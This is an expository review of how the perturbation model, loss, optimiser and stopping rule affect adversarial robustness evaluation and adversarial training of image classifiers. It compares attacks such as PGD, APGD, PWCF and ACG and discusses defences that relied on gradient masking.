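# How the choice of perturbation model, loss and optimiser affects adversarial robustness evaluation and adversarial training

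## The optimisation problem behind a robustness test

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that makes a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. Most research concerns image classifiers, which use a picture's pixel values to assign it one label from a fixed list. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" for the altered inputs in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They changed photographs so little that the difference was hard to see, yet AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, labelled every altered picture in their figure an ostrich.

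The direction of such a change matters far more than its size. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, Szegedy and colleagues reduced a small network's accuracy to zero using changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet the classifier still labelled about half of them correctly. Random trials therefore reveal little about how a model behaves under the worst small change, and finding that change is an optimisation problem.

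### Two ways to pose the search

Write x for the original input, y for its true label and x′ for the changed input. The classifier f gives each class a score and predicts the class with the highest one. A distance d measures the size of the change. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, set out the two problems that testers solve in practice. One fixes a budget ε, the largest change that the test permits, and looks for the most damaging input within it:

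> maximise L(f(x′), y) over x′, subject to d(x, x′) ≤ ε

Here L is a loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. An algorithm for this problem is a fixed-budget attack. The other problem drops the budget and asks for the smallest change that works:

> minimise d(x, x′) over x′, subject to f(x′) scoring some wrong class at least as high as y

An algorithm for this problem is called a minimum-norm attack. For images, both problems also require every pixel of x′ to stay between 0 and 1 so that x′ is a valid image. The minimum-norm version is the older of the two. Szegedy and colleagues used it to target a wrong label they had chosen, and warned that the smallest change might not be unique and that they could only approximate it.

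Most tests measure the change to an input with one of four distances. For the change (0.3, −0.4, 0, 0), the ℓ0 distance is 2, the number of changed entries; the ℓ1 distance is 0.7, the sum of the absolute changes; the ℓ2 distance is 0.5, the Euclidean length; and the ℓ∞ distance is 0.4, the largest absolute change. A change of 0.3 in all four entries is smaller than the first change under ℓ∞ but larger under the other three distances. A distance and a budget together make up the perturbation model, which defines the allowed changes.

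The robustness radius of an input is the size of the smallest change that makes the model err on it, or zero if the model errs already. Robust accuracy at ε is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under every change of size at most ε. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) expresses this as the share of inputs whose radius exceeds ε. Plotting robust accuracy against ε gives the robustness curve. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019) proposed reporting this curve instead of results at single values of ε, though it plots the error rate, which is one minus the accuracy. Running a minimum-norm attack once on each input estimates the whole curve, whereas a fixed-budget attack estimates one point on it.

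Testing at a single perturbation budget can mislead, because the ranking of two networks can reverse at another budget. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, compared several networks under ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. At a budget of 1/255, a single step on the usual colour scale, a network trained on adversarial examples kept 62% robust accuracy, and a network trained against a provable bound on its error kept 57%. At 8/255, the first kept 8% and the second 27%. Both budgets fall within the range that researchers commonly use. Risse and colleagues also surveyed 22 papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2019 and 2020, and found that 12 reported results for only one budget.

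### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

Exact methods can solve the minimum-norm problem for small networks of certain kinds. For large networks, testers rely on searches that follow the gradient of the loss. The loss has many separate peaks as x′ varies, so a search can stop at a low one.

Any change an attack finds that makes the model err is a real counterexample. If a minimum-norm attack finds one of size 0.7, the true radius is at most 0.7. When a fixed-budget attack fails on an input, however, a damaging change may still exist in a part of the permitted region that the search missed. Measured robust accuracy is therefore at least as high as the true figure. As Scionis and colleagues point out, a high score may reflect a strong defence or a weak attack, and readers cannot tell which from the score alone.

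Testers can narrow the gap by running several attacks and keeping the most damaging result for each input. Each added attack can only tighten the estimate or leave it unchanged. Other methods instead compute a guaranteed lower bound on the radius, but researchers are still working on making those bounds tight without excessive computation.

### What the tester chooses

Before the search starts, the tester chooses the distance, the budget, the loss, the attack optimiser (the search algorithm) and the stopping rule.

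The two most common losses are cross-entropy loss and margin loss. Cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true class. Margin loss is the highest wrong-class score minus the true-class score, so it is positive exactly when the model misclassifies the input. The two losses always agree on which of two changes is worse when there are two classes, but they can disagree when there are three. Suppose one permitted change leaves the probabilities at 0.36 for the true class and 0.32 for each of the others, while a second leaves 0.40 for the true class, 0.45 for one wrong class and 0.15 for the last. The first change has the higher cross-entropy loss, 1.02 against 0.92, but only the second makes the model misclassify the input. A search that maximised cross-entropy perfectly and kept only its best point would select the first change and wrongly count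 the input as robust.

Liang and colleagues found that the stopping rule often ends the search too early. They ran two attacks from AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that became the standard test for image classifiers, well past the default iteration limit. The iteration at which the attacks reached their best points varied widely between images and was usually past the default limit. Any early stop inflates the radius in a minimum-norm test, but in a fixed-budget test, increasing the loss further does not change the result once the model has misclassified the image.

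Of the five choices, the distance and budget define which changes to the input are allowed, while the loss, optimiser and stopping rule determine how well the test searches them. If a longer search lowers robust accuracy at the same distance and budget, the lower figure is closer to the truth and the tester can discard the higher one. If a different distance lowers it, both figures may be correct, because each applies to a different set of changes.

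### Projected gradient descent

The most common attack optimiser is projected gradient descent, or PGD. In an attack it climbs the loss, despite the name. Each step moves x′ in a direction that increases the loss and then brings it back into the permitted region:

> x′ₜ₊₁ = P( x′ₜ + α · ∇L(x′ₜ) )

The gradient ∇L is the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel value increases, α is the step size, and P is the projection, which replaces a point outside the permitted region with the nearest point inside it. For ℓ∞, attackers usually keep only the sign of each gradient entry, so every pixel with a non-zero gradient moves by the same amount, α. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) used a single such step, with α equal to the whole budget, and called it the fast gradient sign method. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*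 (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made the repeated version the standard attack.

The projection depends on the distance. Let δ = x′ − x be the total change so far.

> ℓ∞: replace each entry δᵢ by max(−ε, min(ε, δᵢ))
>
> ℓ2: if ‖δ‖₂ > ε, replace δ by ε · δ / ‖δ‖₂; otherwise leave it alone

With a budget of 0.25, the change (0.3, −0.4, 0, 0) becomes (0.25, −0.25, 0, 0) under the ℓ∞ rule and (0.15, −0.2, 0, 0) under the ℓ2 rule. The ℓ∞ rule clips every entry that exceeds the budget to the same size, while the ℓ2 rule rescales the whole change and so preserves the proportions between entries. A second projection is needed to keep pixel values within their limits. Liang and colleagues prove that under ℓ∞, applying the two projections in either order gives the nearest permitted point. Under ℓ2, the result is always a permitted point, but in general not the nearest one.

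Mądry and colleagues tested how reliably PGD finds high-loss points by running it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, although the end points were far apart and lay in nearly perpendicular directions from the original image. They took this as evidence that no other gradient-based method would do much better. The results are decent evidence that PGD is consistent, but every run used the same loss and algorithm, and they acknowledge that there may be isolated, higher maxima that such searches rarely find.

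### The same search inside training

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. With θ for the model's weights and S for the set of permitted changes, Mądry and colleagues write the goal as a min-max problem:

> minimise over θ the average, over training pairs (x, y), of [ the maximum over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximisation is the fixed-budget attack described above. Each training step runs PGD on each example in a batch against the current weights, and the weight optimiser then adjusts θ to reduce the loss on the altered examples. The attack is recomputed for each batch because the weights have changed. The networks that Mądry and colleagues trained this way kept about 89% accuracy on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10 against the strongest attacks in their own evaluation.

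This recipe assumes that the inner search comes close to the true maximum. Liang and colleagues use a model with a single weight to show what can go wrong when it doesn't. The loss is max(θx′, 0)², the input x′ may range from −1 to 1, and training starts at θ = 1. The worst input is x′ = 1, where the gradient with respect to θ is 2 and the update moves the weight towards the safe value of 0. But the loss is flat at x′ = 0, and if the inner search halts there, the gradient with respect to θ is 0 and the weight never moves. Practitioners nonetheless routinely cut the inner search short, since it runs for every example in every pass through the data.

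All five of the tester's choices thus come up again in training. A poor search in a test gives a wrong robustness estimate for a fixed model, but during training it changes the model that is produced.

### Two classifiers and three distances

For a linear classifier, the optimisation problem can be solved exactly, without running an attack. The classifier gives an input x the score w · x + b, where w is a list of weights and b is an offset. In this example, a positive score means the correct class, and a score of zero or below counts as an error. Classifier A has weights (2, 0, 0, 0) and classifier B has weights (1, 1, 1, 1). Their offsets are set so that both give the same input a score of +1. For simplicity, the example ignores the limits on pixel values.

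A change δ moves the score by w · δ, so an error requires w · δ ≤ −1. Hölder's inequality limits what a change of a given size can do:

> |w · δ| ≤ (size of δ) × (dual norm of w)

The dual norm measures the size of the weights, and its form depends on the distance used to measure the perturbation. For ℓ∞ it is the sum of the absolute weights, for ℓ2 it is their Euclidean length, and for ℓ1 it is the largest absolute weight. All the weights contribute in the ℓ∞ case because every entry can change by the full ε at once. An ℓ1 budget limits the total change across entries, and no way of dividing it has more effect than putting it all on the entry with the largest absolute weight.

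Rearranging the inequality shows that any change that causes an error has a size of at least the score divided by the dual norm of the weights. Risse and colleagues give a change that attains this minimum for each distance, so the radius is exactly this quotient.

| Distance | Radius of A | Radius of B | Smallest change for A | Smallest change for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 1/2 = 0.5 | 1/4 = 0.25 | −0.5 on the first entry, anything up to ±0.5 on the rest | −0.25 on every entry |
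| ℓ2 | 1/2 = 0.5 | 1/2 = 0.5 | −0.5 on the first entry | −0.25 on every entry |
| ℓ1 | 1/2 = 0.5 | 1/1 = 1 | −0.5 on the first entry | reductions that add up to 1, split in any way |

Classifier A is twice as robust as classifier B under ℓ∞, equally robust under ℓ2, and half as robust under ℓ1.

Infinitely many changes attain the radius in the last cell of the table. Against B, for example, (−1, 0, 0, 0), (−0.5, −0.5, 0, 0) and (−0.25, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25) all bring the score to zero and have ℓ1 size 1. The first concentrates the change on a single entry and the third spreads it evenly, so they differ in what researchers call the solution pattern. Two correct solvers can therefore return different changes but the same radius.

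The gap between the distances widens with the number of entries. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 entries. If A has a single nonzero weight of √3072, about 55, and B has a weight of 1 on every entry, their radii are still equal under ℓ2. Under ℓ∞, A's radius is about 55 times B's, and under ℓ1, B's is about 55 times A's. Goodfellow and colleagues used the ℓ∞ part of this argument to explain why adversarial examples exist. Many tiny changes, each aligned with its weight, add up to a large shift in the score. Their linear classifier for telling handwritten threes from sevens had an error rate of 1.6%, which an ℓ∞ change of 0.25 raised to 99%.

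Göpfert and colleagues proved that, for one linear classifier, changing the distance only stretches or compresses the robustness curve, because every radius changes by the same factor. This factor differs between classifiers, which is why the order of A and B reverses. The difference can also make two curves cross under one distance but not another. Risse and colleagues construct a pair of linear classifiers whose curves cross under ℓ2 but not under ℓ∞. Deep networks have curved decision boundaries, so even within one network the radii do not all change by the same factor. Göpfert and colleagues took a parabola as the boundary and placed a set of points all at ℓ2 distance 1 from it. The ℓ2 curve drops from full to zero accuracy in one jump, while the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ curves for the same points descend in steps.

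### Four levels of effect

Changing the distance, budget, loss, optimiser or stopping rule can affect the perturbation, the score or the ranking of models. Sometimes only the perturbation changes, as when two solvers return different ℓ1 solutions against B with the same radius. In other cases the score, either the radius or the robust accuracy, changes too. If a better optimiser lowers every model's robust accuracy by three points, the ranking stays the same. If it lowers some models' accuracy more than others', the ranking may change.

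The fourth is the verdict on a defence. Suppose a developer offers B as a hardened replacement for A. A test with an ℓ1 budget of 0.7 supports the claim because A errs and B does not, but a test with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 refutes it because B errs and A does not. A weak attack can miss B's ℓ∞ failure even with the same norm and budget. If the attack changes only one entry of the input at a time, it lowers B's score from 1 to 0.7, and B appears to survive. Changing all four entries by 0.3 lowers the score to −0.2, and B errs.

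## Different losses and solvers find different perturbations

Classifier B has infinitely many smallest ℓ1 changes, so two correct solvers can return different ones. Liang and colleagues looked for the same effect in deep networks. They varied the distance, the loss and the solver (the attack optimiser), and compared the resulting perturbations and the robust accuracy. One solver was their own. It searches differently from PGD, and its design accounts for some of the results.

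### A solver with a convergence test

PGD needs a projection onto the permitted region, and for most distances there is no formula for one. The solver that Liang and colleagues use, PyGRANSO with Constraint-Folding (PWCF), does without projections. It first appeared in *Optimization for Robustness Evaluation beyond ℓp Metrics* (2022) and builds on PyGRANSO, a general-purpose program for optimisation under constraints. The search may leave the permitted region and come back. What holds it near the region is a penalty, which the solver tries to make as small as possible:

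> φ(x′) = −μ · L(f(x′), y) + v(x′)

Here v is the total amount by which x′ breaks the constraints, and the weight μ sets how much the loss counts against them. Each iteration has four steps:

1. The solver replaces the loss and the constraints with linear approximations around the current point, adds a quadratic term for curvature, and solves this simpler problem to get a search direction. Repeating this step is known as sequential quadratic programming. The method is "quasi-Newton" because it estimates the curvature from how the gradient changed over earlier iterations, which avoids computing second derivatives.
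2. If the direction promises too small a reduction in v, the solver lowers μ and computes a new direction.
3. A line search tries different step lengths along the direction until φ has fallen far enough.
4. The solver updates its curvature estimate and applies the stopping test.

PyGRANSO is slow on images when used naively, because each pixel value has its own limits and every added constraint makes the simpler problem in step 1 harder. Constraint folding merges these limits into one constraint. It calculates how far each entry exceeds its limits and requires the Euclidean length of the vector of excesses to be zero. For an image with entries (1.03, 0.5, −0.04, 0.2) and limits of 0 and 1, the excesses are (0.03, 0, 0.04, 0) and the length is 0.05. The length is zero exactly when every entry is within its limits, so folding leaves the permitted region unchanged. The folded constraint has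 a kink where it reaches zero, which would stop many solvers, but PyGRANSO only requires functions to be differentiable almost everywhere.

Liang and colleagues treat the ℓ∞ budget in the same way. The gradient of an ℓ∞ distance is nonzero only at the largest entry or entries, so a solver that used it directly might change only a few pixels per iteration. They therefore write the budget as a separate limit on each entry and fold those limits together.

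Cross-entropy and margin loss can both grow without bound, so a solver may keep raising the loss instead of satisfying the constraints. PWCF therefore clips both losses. It caps margin loss at 0.01, just past the point of misclassification, and cross-entropy at ln N for N classes, which is about 2.3 for ten classes and 4.6 for a hundred. When cross-entropy exceeds ln N, the true class has a probability below 1/N, so some other class must have a higher probability.

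The two caps take effect at different points. In the earlier three-class example, the model misclassified an input at a cross-entropy of 0.92, below the three-class cap of about 1.1. With clipped cross-entropy, the solver can therefore keep perturbing an image that the model already gets wrong, whereas clipped margin loss can barely increase any further.

PWCF also uses restarts, because a search from a single starting point may end at a poor local optimum. For the fixed-budget accuracy tests, it ran 40 iterations from each of ten random starting points. It then picked the run with the highest loss among those that satisfied the constraints or, if none did, the run with the smallest violation. It continued only that run, for up to 400 iterations.

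The search ends early if the total constraint violation is below a tolerance, which Liang and colleagues usually set at 0.01, and the point is nearly stationary, meaning that no small move is expected to improve it. To test for stationarity, PyGRANSO looks for a weighted combination of recent gradients that is close to zero. Checking for a single small gradient would not work at a kink. For example, the function |t| has slope −1 to the left of its minimum and +1 to the right, however close the search gets, but the average of the two slopes is zero. If the search reaches the iteration limit without passing both tests, the user can see how far it was from passing and decide whether to run it longer.

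AutoAttack gives no such warning. Its main fixed-budget attack, APGD, is a version of PGD that sets its step size automatically. By default, it runs for 100 iterations from each of five starting points and keeps the best result. Liang and colleagues found that 100 iterations are usually too few, based on histograms covering 88 images from CIFAR-10 and 85 from ImageNet-100, a set of larger photographs in 100 classes. They had raised the limit to 500 iterations for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for ImageNet-100, and they warn that even this may be too few.

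Stopping an attack before it reaches its highest-loss point seems to distort the loss much more than the measured robust accuracy, at least for models like those tested by Yamamura, Sato and colleagues (2022) in *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method*. They tracked the share of images that APGD broke as the iterations went by. The share rose quickly and had almost levelled off early in the 100-iteration run. Increasing the number of runs from one to five broke only another 0.07% to 0.36% of images across 17 models for CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

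PWCF's own test doesn't guarantee the best solution either, because a low local maximum is also stationary. Liang and colleagues tested PWCF under the ℓ1.5 and ℓ8 distances, which use the ℓ2 formula with a different exponent. They estimated the radius of each of 60 CIFAR-10 images with a minimum-norm search, then ran fixed-budget attacks at 0.8 and 1.2 times that radius. Perfect searches would give a robust accuracy of 100% at the smaller budget and 0% at the larger one. PWCF gave 98.33% and 13% under ℓ1.5, and 93.33% and 1% under ℓ8.

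At the larger budget, the first search had already found a damaging change for every image, so the 13% were images on which the second search failed to find one. The shortfall at the smaller budget arose because the first search had overestimated the radius of a few images by at least a quarter.

PWCF was about ten times slower than APGD in fixed-budget tests, though usually faster than FAB, AutoAttack's minimum-norm attack. At each step, FAB approximates the decision boundary as linear and moves towards it. Under ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, PWCF and FAB found similar mean radii, 1.00 and 1.02 respectively. They often disagreed on single images, and the standard deviation of the difference was 0.25.

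### Measuring how concentrated a perturbation is

To compare solution patterns, Liang and colleagues divide the ℓ1 size of a perturbation by its ℓ2 size:

> sparsity ratio = ‖δ‖₁ / ‖δ‖₂

For the change (0.3, −0.4, 0, 0), the ratio is 0.7 / 0.5 = 1.4. The ratio ranges from 1, when only one entry changes, to √n, when all n entries change by equal magnitudes. This maximum is 2 for four entries and about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image. When k entries change by equal magnitudes, the ratio is √k, so the squared ratio can be read as an effective number of changed entries. Doubling the whole perturbation does not change the ratio.

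The ratio describes only how evenly a perturbation is spread, not which pixels change or in which direction. The changes (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1) are perpendicular, yet both have a ratio of 2. Two solvers with identical sparsity histograms could therefore find quite different perturbations.

### Distance, loss and solver each change the pattern

Liang and colleagues computed this ratio for 500 ImageNet-100 images, using a network without adversarial training. The choice of distance had the clearest effect. With the solver and loss fixed, the ratios rose from ℓ1 to ℓ2 to ℓ∞. Perturbations were most concentrated under ℓ1. Under ℓ2 they tend to change many entries by very unequal amounts, and under ℓ∞ they change many entries by similar amounts. We would expect this order from the linear classifiers in the previous section.

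The loss also mattered, more for PWCF than for APGD. The different caps on the two losses may partly explain this, since they stop PWCF at different depths beyond the decision boundary. For a photograph of a fish attacked by PWCF under ℓ2, margin loss gave a sparser result than cross-entropy, leaving more of the changes close to zero. *Implications of Solution Patterns on Adversarial Robustness*, a shorter workshop paper by the same team, Liang and colleagues, shows the reverse for the same photograph under ℓ1. Each comparison uses only one image, so they establish only that either loss can give the sparser result.

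Changing only the solver changed the spread of the ratios. PWCF's perturbations varied more in sparsity than APGD's with the same distance and loss, and more than FAB's in the minimum-norm tests. Liang and colleagues present all these results as histograms, without summary statistics, so the reader must judge the size of the differences by eye.

A network can also learn to tell attacks apart by their perturbations. Souri, Khorramshahi and colleagues (2021), in *Identification of Attack-Specific Signatures in Adversarial Examples*, trained a network to identify which of five attacks, if any, had been used on a CIFAR-10 image. It was right 94.2% of the time when given both the image and its perturbation, and 57.5% of the time when given only the image.

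Much of that success could come from differences in the perturbation model, because the five attacks included ℓ2 attacks, ℓ∞ attacks and one that altered a small patch. PGD and the ℓ∞ version of the Carlini–Wagner attack make the fairest comparison, because they used the same distance measure and the same three budgets but different losses and search methods. The network recognised 99.9% of the PGD perturbations and 71.6% of the Carlini–Wagner ones. So PGD, at least, left a recognisable trace, though that trace may only reflect its step size.

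Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, come closer to repeating the sparsity measurement. They attacked nine network architectures on four image datasets, under distances from ℓ1 to ℓ2 in small steps. One of their two measures is the same ratio, rescaled to run from 0 for an even change to 1 for a change to a single entry:

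> Hoyer measure = (√n − ‖δ‖₁/‖δ‖₂) / (√n − 1)

The change (0.3, −0.4, 0, 0) scores (2 − 1.4) / (2 − 1) = 0.6. The other measure is the Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality. Here it measures how unequally the change is divided among the pixels.

Unlike Liang and colleagues, Duhme and colleagues set the budget for every network, dataset and distance so that accuracy fell to one third of its value on unaltered images. All the attacks thus had about the same effect on accuracy, and any remaining difference between them was in their pattern. Sparsity generally fell as the distance moved from ℓ1 towards ℓ2, but not steadily. Both measures had a peak near ℓ1.3, although researchers usually associate sparse perturbations with ℓ1.

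Duhme and colleagues found that sparsity jumped between ℓ1 and ℓ1.01, even though the distance measure hardly changes. They attribute this mainly to the solver, since they used a version of APGD at exactly ℓ1 and had to switch to Auto-Frank-Wolfe for everything above it. They give conflicting accounts of which solver's perturbations were sparser on the two graded measures. When they counted changed entries, APGD's perturbations were denser for most networks. The evidence that the solver affects sparsity is therefore stronger than the evidence about which solver produces sparser perturbations.

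Adversarial training also changed the patterns. Against ordinary networks, APGD's ℓ1 perturbations were visibly more concentrated on the main object than Auto-Frank-Wolfe's. After adversarial training, this difference largely disappeared, and attacks near ℓ1 had to alter almost the whole image. Patterns measured on an undefended network, like those in Liang and colleagues' histograms, may therefore not hold for the defended networks whose robust accuracy people want to know.

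### Many perturbations can be equally good

Liang and colleagues attribute the variety of perturbations to the size of the budget. When ε is larger than an image's radius, the permitted region extends past the decision boundary, and the model errs at every point in the region beyond that boundary. If the loss depends only on whether the model errs, all of these points maximise it, so there are infinitely many optimal perturbations, some sparse and some dense.

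Classifier B, for example, has weights (1, 1, 1, 1), a score of +1 and an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. At a budget of exactly 0.5, only (−0.25, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25) causes an error. At a budget of 1.2, (−1.2, 0, 0, 0) takes the score to −0.2 and (−0.6, −0.6, −0.6, −0.6) takes it to −1.4, so both cause an error. Both have ℓ2 size 1.2, but their sparsity ratios are 1 and 2, the lowest and highest possible values.

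Whether the two perturbations tie depends on the loss. If the margin loss is minus the score, then without a cap the losses are 0.2 and 1.4, and the even change is the only maximiser. With PWCF's cap, both losses are 0.01, so both perturbations are maximisers. Clipping therefore enlarges the set of maximisers, which may be one source of the wider spread in PWCF's results. Deep networks have curved boundaries and more than two classes, so even an uncapped loss can have several local maxima of nearly equal value.

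Common budgets are easily large enough for such ties to occur. On 88 CIFAR-10 images, the median ℓ1 radius that PWCF found was 7.29, while the usual ℓ1 budget is 12.

Mądry and colleagues had already seen a related kind of variety in their 100,000 PGD runs, which used a single loss and a single solver. In networks with and without adversarial training, the runs reached end points that had similar losses but were about as far apart as random points in the permitted region. The loss dipped along the straight line between two end points, so they were separate local maxima, but it stayed well above its value at a random point.

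Mądry and colleagues recorded where the end points lay, which Liang and colleagues' sparsity ratio does not measure. Both results show that very different perturbations can reach about the same loss.

### How much the scores moved

Liang and colleagues measured robust accuracy on different networks from the one they used for their histograms. Each of the two CIFAR-10 networks was adversarially trained under the same distance used to test it. The ImageNet-100 network was trained against a perceptual attack, which measures changes by their effect on another network's internal features. The table leaves out a CIFAR-10 test under ℓ1, where the network lost nearly all its accuracy. Under "both", an image counts as robust only if it survived the solver with each loss, and under "all four", only if it survived both solvers with both losses.

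| Dataset, distance and budget | No attack | APGD, cross-entropy | PWCF, cross-entropy | APGD, margin | PWCF, margin | APGD, both | PWCF, both | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 94.61% | 81.81% | 81.99% | 81.06% | 81.02% | 80.92% | 80.87% | 80.77% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 0.03 | 90.81% | 69.44% | 88.71% | 67.71% | 68.20% | 67.33% | 68.17% | 67.26% |
| ImageNet-100, ℓ2, 4.7 | 75.04% | 42.44% | 42.50% | 44.06% | 43.52% | 40.86% | 40.60% | 40.46% |
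| ImageNet-100, ℓ∞, 0.016 | 75.04% | 46.78% | 73.92% | 47.54% | 47.72% | 45.20% | 47.72% | 45.12% |

With APGD, margin loss gave the lower and therefore more accurate estimate of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but cross-entropy did so on ImageNet-100. Liang and colleagues say that APGD does better with margin loss, but their ImageNet-100 results contradict this. The table cannot show why the order reverses, because the images, number of classes, network and training all differ between the two datasets.

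Each loss also breaks some images that the other misses. On ImageNet-100 under ℓ2, 44.06% of images survived APGD with margin loss and 40.86% survived both losses, so 3.20% of all images were broken only by cross-entropy. Another 1.58% were broken only by margin loss, and a tester who used just cross-entropy, the stronger loss here, would have missed them.

Under ℓ∞, PWCF with cross-entropy produced two outliers. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was 88.71% with cross-entropy, about two points below the accuracy with no attack, and 68.20% with margin loss. On ImageNet-100, it was 73.92% with cross-entropy and 47.72% with margin loss. Liang and colleagues attribute this to poor scaling. The gradient of cross-entropy grows as the attack progresses while the constraint terms do not, and the solver fails to balance the two. The gradient of margin loss keeps a constant scale.

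These are failed searches, so a tester can discard them. With either loss, APGD found damaging changes within the same budget for at least 19% more of the images. *Optimization for Robustness Evaluation beyond ℓp Metrics* presented PWCF as a solver that works without delicate tuning, but changing only the loss moved its result here by 20 points. A tester who had run only that combination would have greatly overestimated the CIFAR-10 network's robustness.

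### Whether varied patterns make the score unreliable

Liang and colleagues argue that, because the patterns vary, a trustworthy estimate of robust accuracy requires as many solvers as possible, to cover as many patterns as possible. They add that such an estimate may be unattainable if the number of patterns is infinite. They also prefer to report the radius, partly because it does not depend on which of several solutions the solver finds.

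This argument has a gap, because a difference in pattern affects robust accuracy only if one search causes a misclassification and another does not. Liang and colleagues chose an undefended network for their histograms so that every perturbation would succeed. Every combination of solver and loss would therefore have given 0% robust accuracy on those 500 images, however different the perturbations looked. The explanation in terms of equally good maximisers has the same limit, since maximisers that all cause an error on an image have the same effect on robust accuracy.

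The accuracy table gives some support to combining attacks, but less to combining solvers for the sake of their patterns. Running all four combinations of loss and solver lowered robust accuracy by between 0.25 and 1.98 points compared with the best single combination, and most of that drop came from adding the second loss. PWCF produces more varied patterns than APGD, but adding it after APGD had run with both losses lowered robust accuracy by only 0.15 points on CIFAR-10 under ℓ2 and 0.07 under ℓ∞. On ImageNet-100, the drops were 0.40 and 0.08 points respectively.

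A direct test of the argument would take a defended network, select the images that one attack breaks and another misses, and check whether the successful perturbations have an unusual sparsity. Liang and colleagues do not report this comparison. Their evidence indicates that running both losses is worth the extra computation and that the large errors come from optimisation failures. It does not show that unexplored perturbation patterns are inflating the scores.

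Small gains from extra attacks are still only weak evidence that the score is close to the true value. APGD and PWCF both follow gradients, so they can fail on the same image for the same reason. Square Attack, the random search in AutoAttack, doesn't use gradients. It was weaker than APGD in every row of the table, with 87.9% on CIFAR-10 under ℓ2, but it can be useful against a model whose gradients are misleading.

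### A more varied search finds slightly more

Variety can also matter during the search, before there is any final perturbation to measure. Yamamura, Sato and colleagues built an attack on this idea, called Auto Conjugate Gradient or ACG. At each iteration it combines the current gradient g with the previous search direction s:

> sₖ = gₖ + βₖ · sₖ₋₁

The coefficient β depends on how much the gradient has changed since the previous step. Under ℓ∞, ACG moves every pixel by the same amount, in the direction given by the sign of s, and then projects as PGD does. Its successive points lie further apart than APGD's, and the wrong class it promotes changes more often. To quantify this, Yamamura and colleagues defined a diversity index for the points a search visits, and ACG's searches were more diverse than APGD's on this index.

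ACG broke more images than APGD on 63 of 64 defended models under ℓ∞, with both attacks using margin loss and the same number of iterations and restarts. For about three quarters of the models, a single ACG run did at least as well as five APGD runs. But the gains were small: on the 17 CIFAR-100 models, the share of images ACG broke ranged from 0.2 percentage points below APGD's to 1.0 above.

*Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (Yamamura, Oe and colleagues, 2024) gives a larger comparison of losses and solvers, covering 30 defended models under ℓ∞. The solvers were APGD, ACG and a modified ACG that moves further between steps. Each ran with margin loss and with the difference-of-logits-ratio loss, which divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest class scores, giving six robust accuracies per model. The highest and lowest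 of the six differed by 0.35 to 1.52 points, depending on the model. For a CIFAR-10 network that is probably the one in Liang and colleagues' ℓ∞ row, all six fell between 66.31% and 66.89%.

So on these models, a competent choice of gradient solver and margin-type loss changes the score by about a point. This agrees with Mądry and colleagues' conjecture that no gradient-based attack would do much better than PGD, and with most of Liang and colleagues' table. All 30 models came from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended models, so the result is little evidence about defences that make gradients uninformative.

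No solver was strongest on every model. ACG and its modified version were stronger than APGD with margin loss on nearly all of them, but on a CIFAR-10 model that combines two networks, APGD lowered robust accuracy to 69.42%, compared with 69.78% for ACG and 70.10% for the modified version.

Even differences this small can change a ranking. Two of the CIFAR-10 models, one from Gowal and colleagues (2021) and one from Rebuffi and colleagues, share an architecture and have nearly equal robustness. Under APGD with the ratio loss, their robust accuracies were 68.33% and 67.85%. Under the modified ACG, with the same loss and budget, they fell by 1.33 and 0.61 points to 67.00% and 67.24%, which reversed the order. Because the distance and budget were the same, the lower figure for each model is the better estimate, and by these estimates the second model is more robust.

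## Defences that failed when the loss or the attack changed

On ordinary adversarially trained networks, good gradient attacks differ by only about a point in the robust accuracy they measure, because the networks' gradients lead towards damaging changes to the input. Some other defences make the gradients useless for finding these changes without removing them, which researchers call gradient masking. Against such defences, a different loss or attack at the same distance and budget has lowered robust accuracy by 30 points or more. Between 2018 and 2020, three papers re-tested published defences and overturned many of the claims made for them.

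### Three ways to hide a gradient

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018. They attacked each one under the distance and budget its developers had chosen. Seven masked their gradients by design, and the attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. The other two were forms of adversarial training, including that of Mądry and colleagues, and the attacks did not disprove their robustness claims.

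The seven defences hid their gradients in three ways. Some contained an operation with no useful derivative, some added randomness when classifying an image, and some ran such a long chain of computations that the gradient vanished or exploded during backpropagation.

Thermometer encoding has no useful derivative. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros; with ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere. The developers designed an attack on the encoded values, used it for adversarial training, and reported 80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031.

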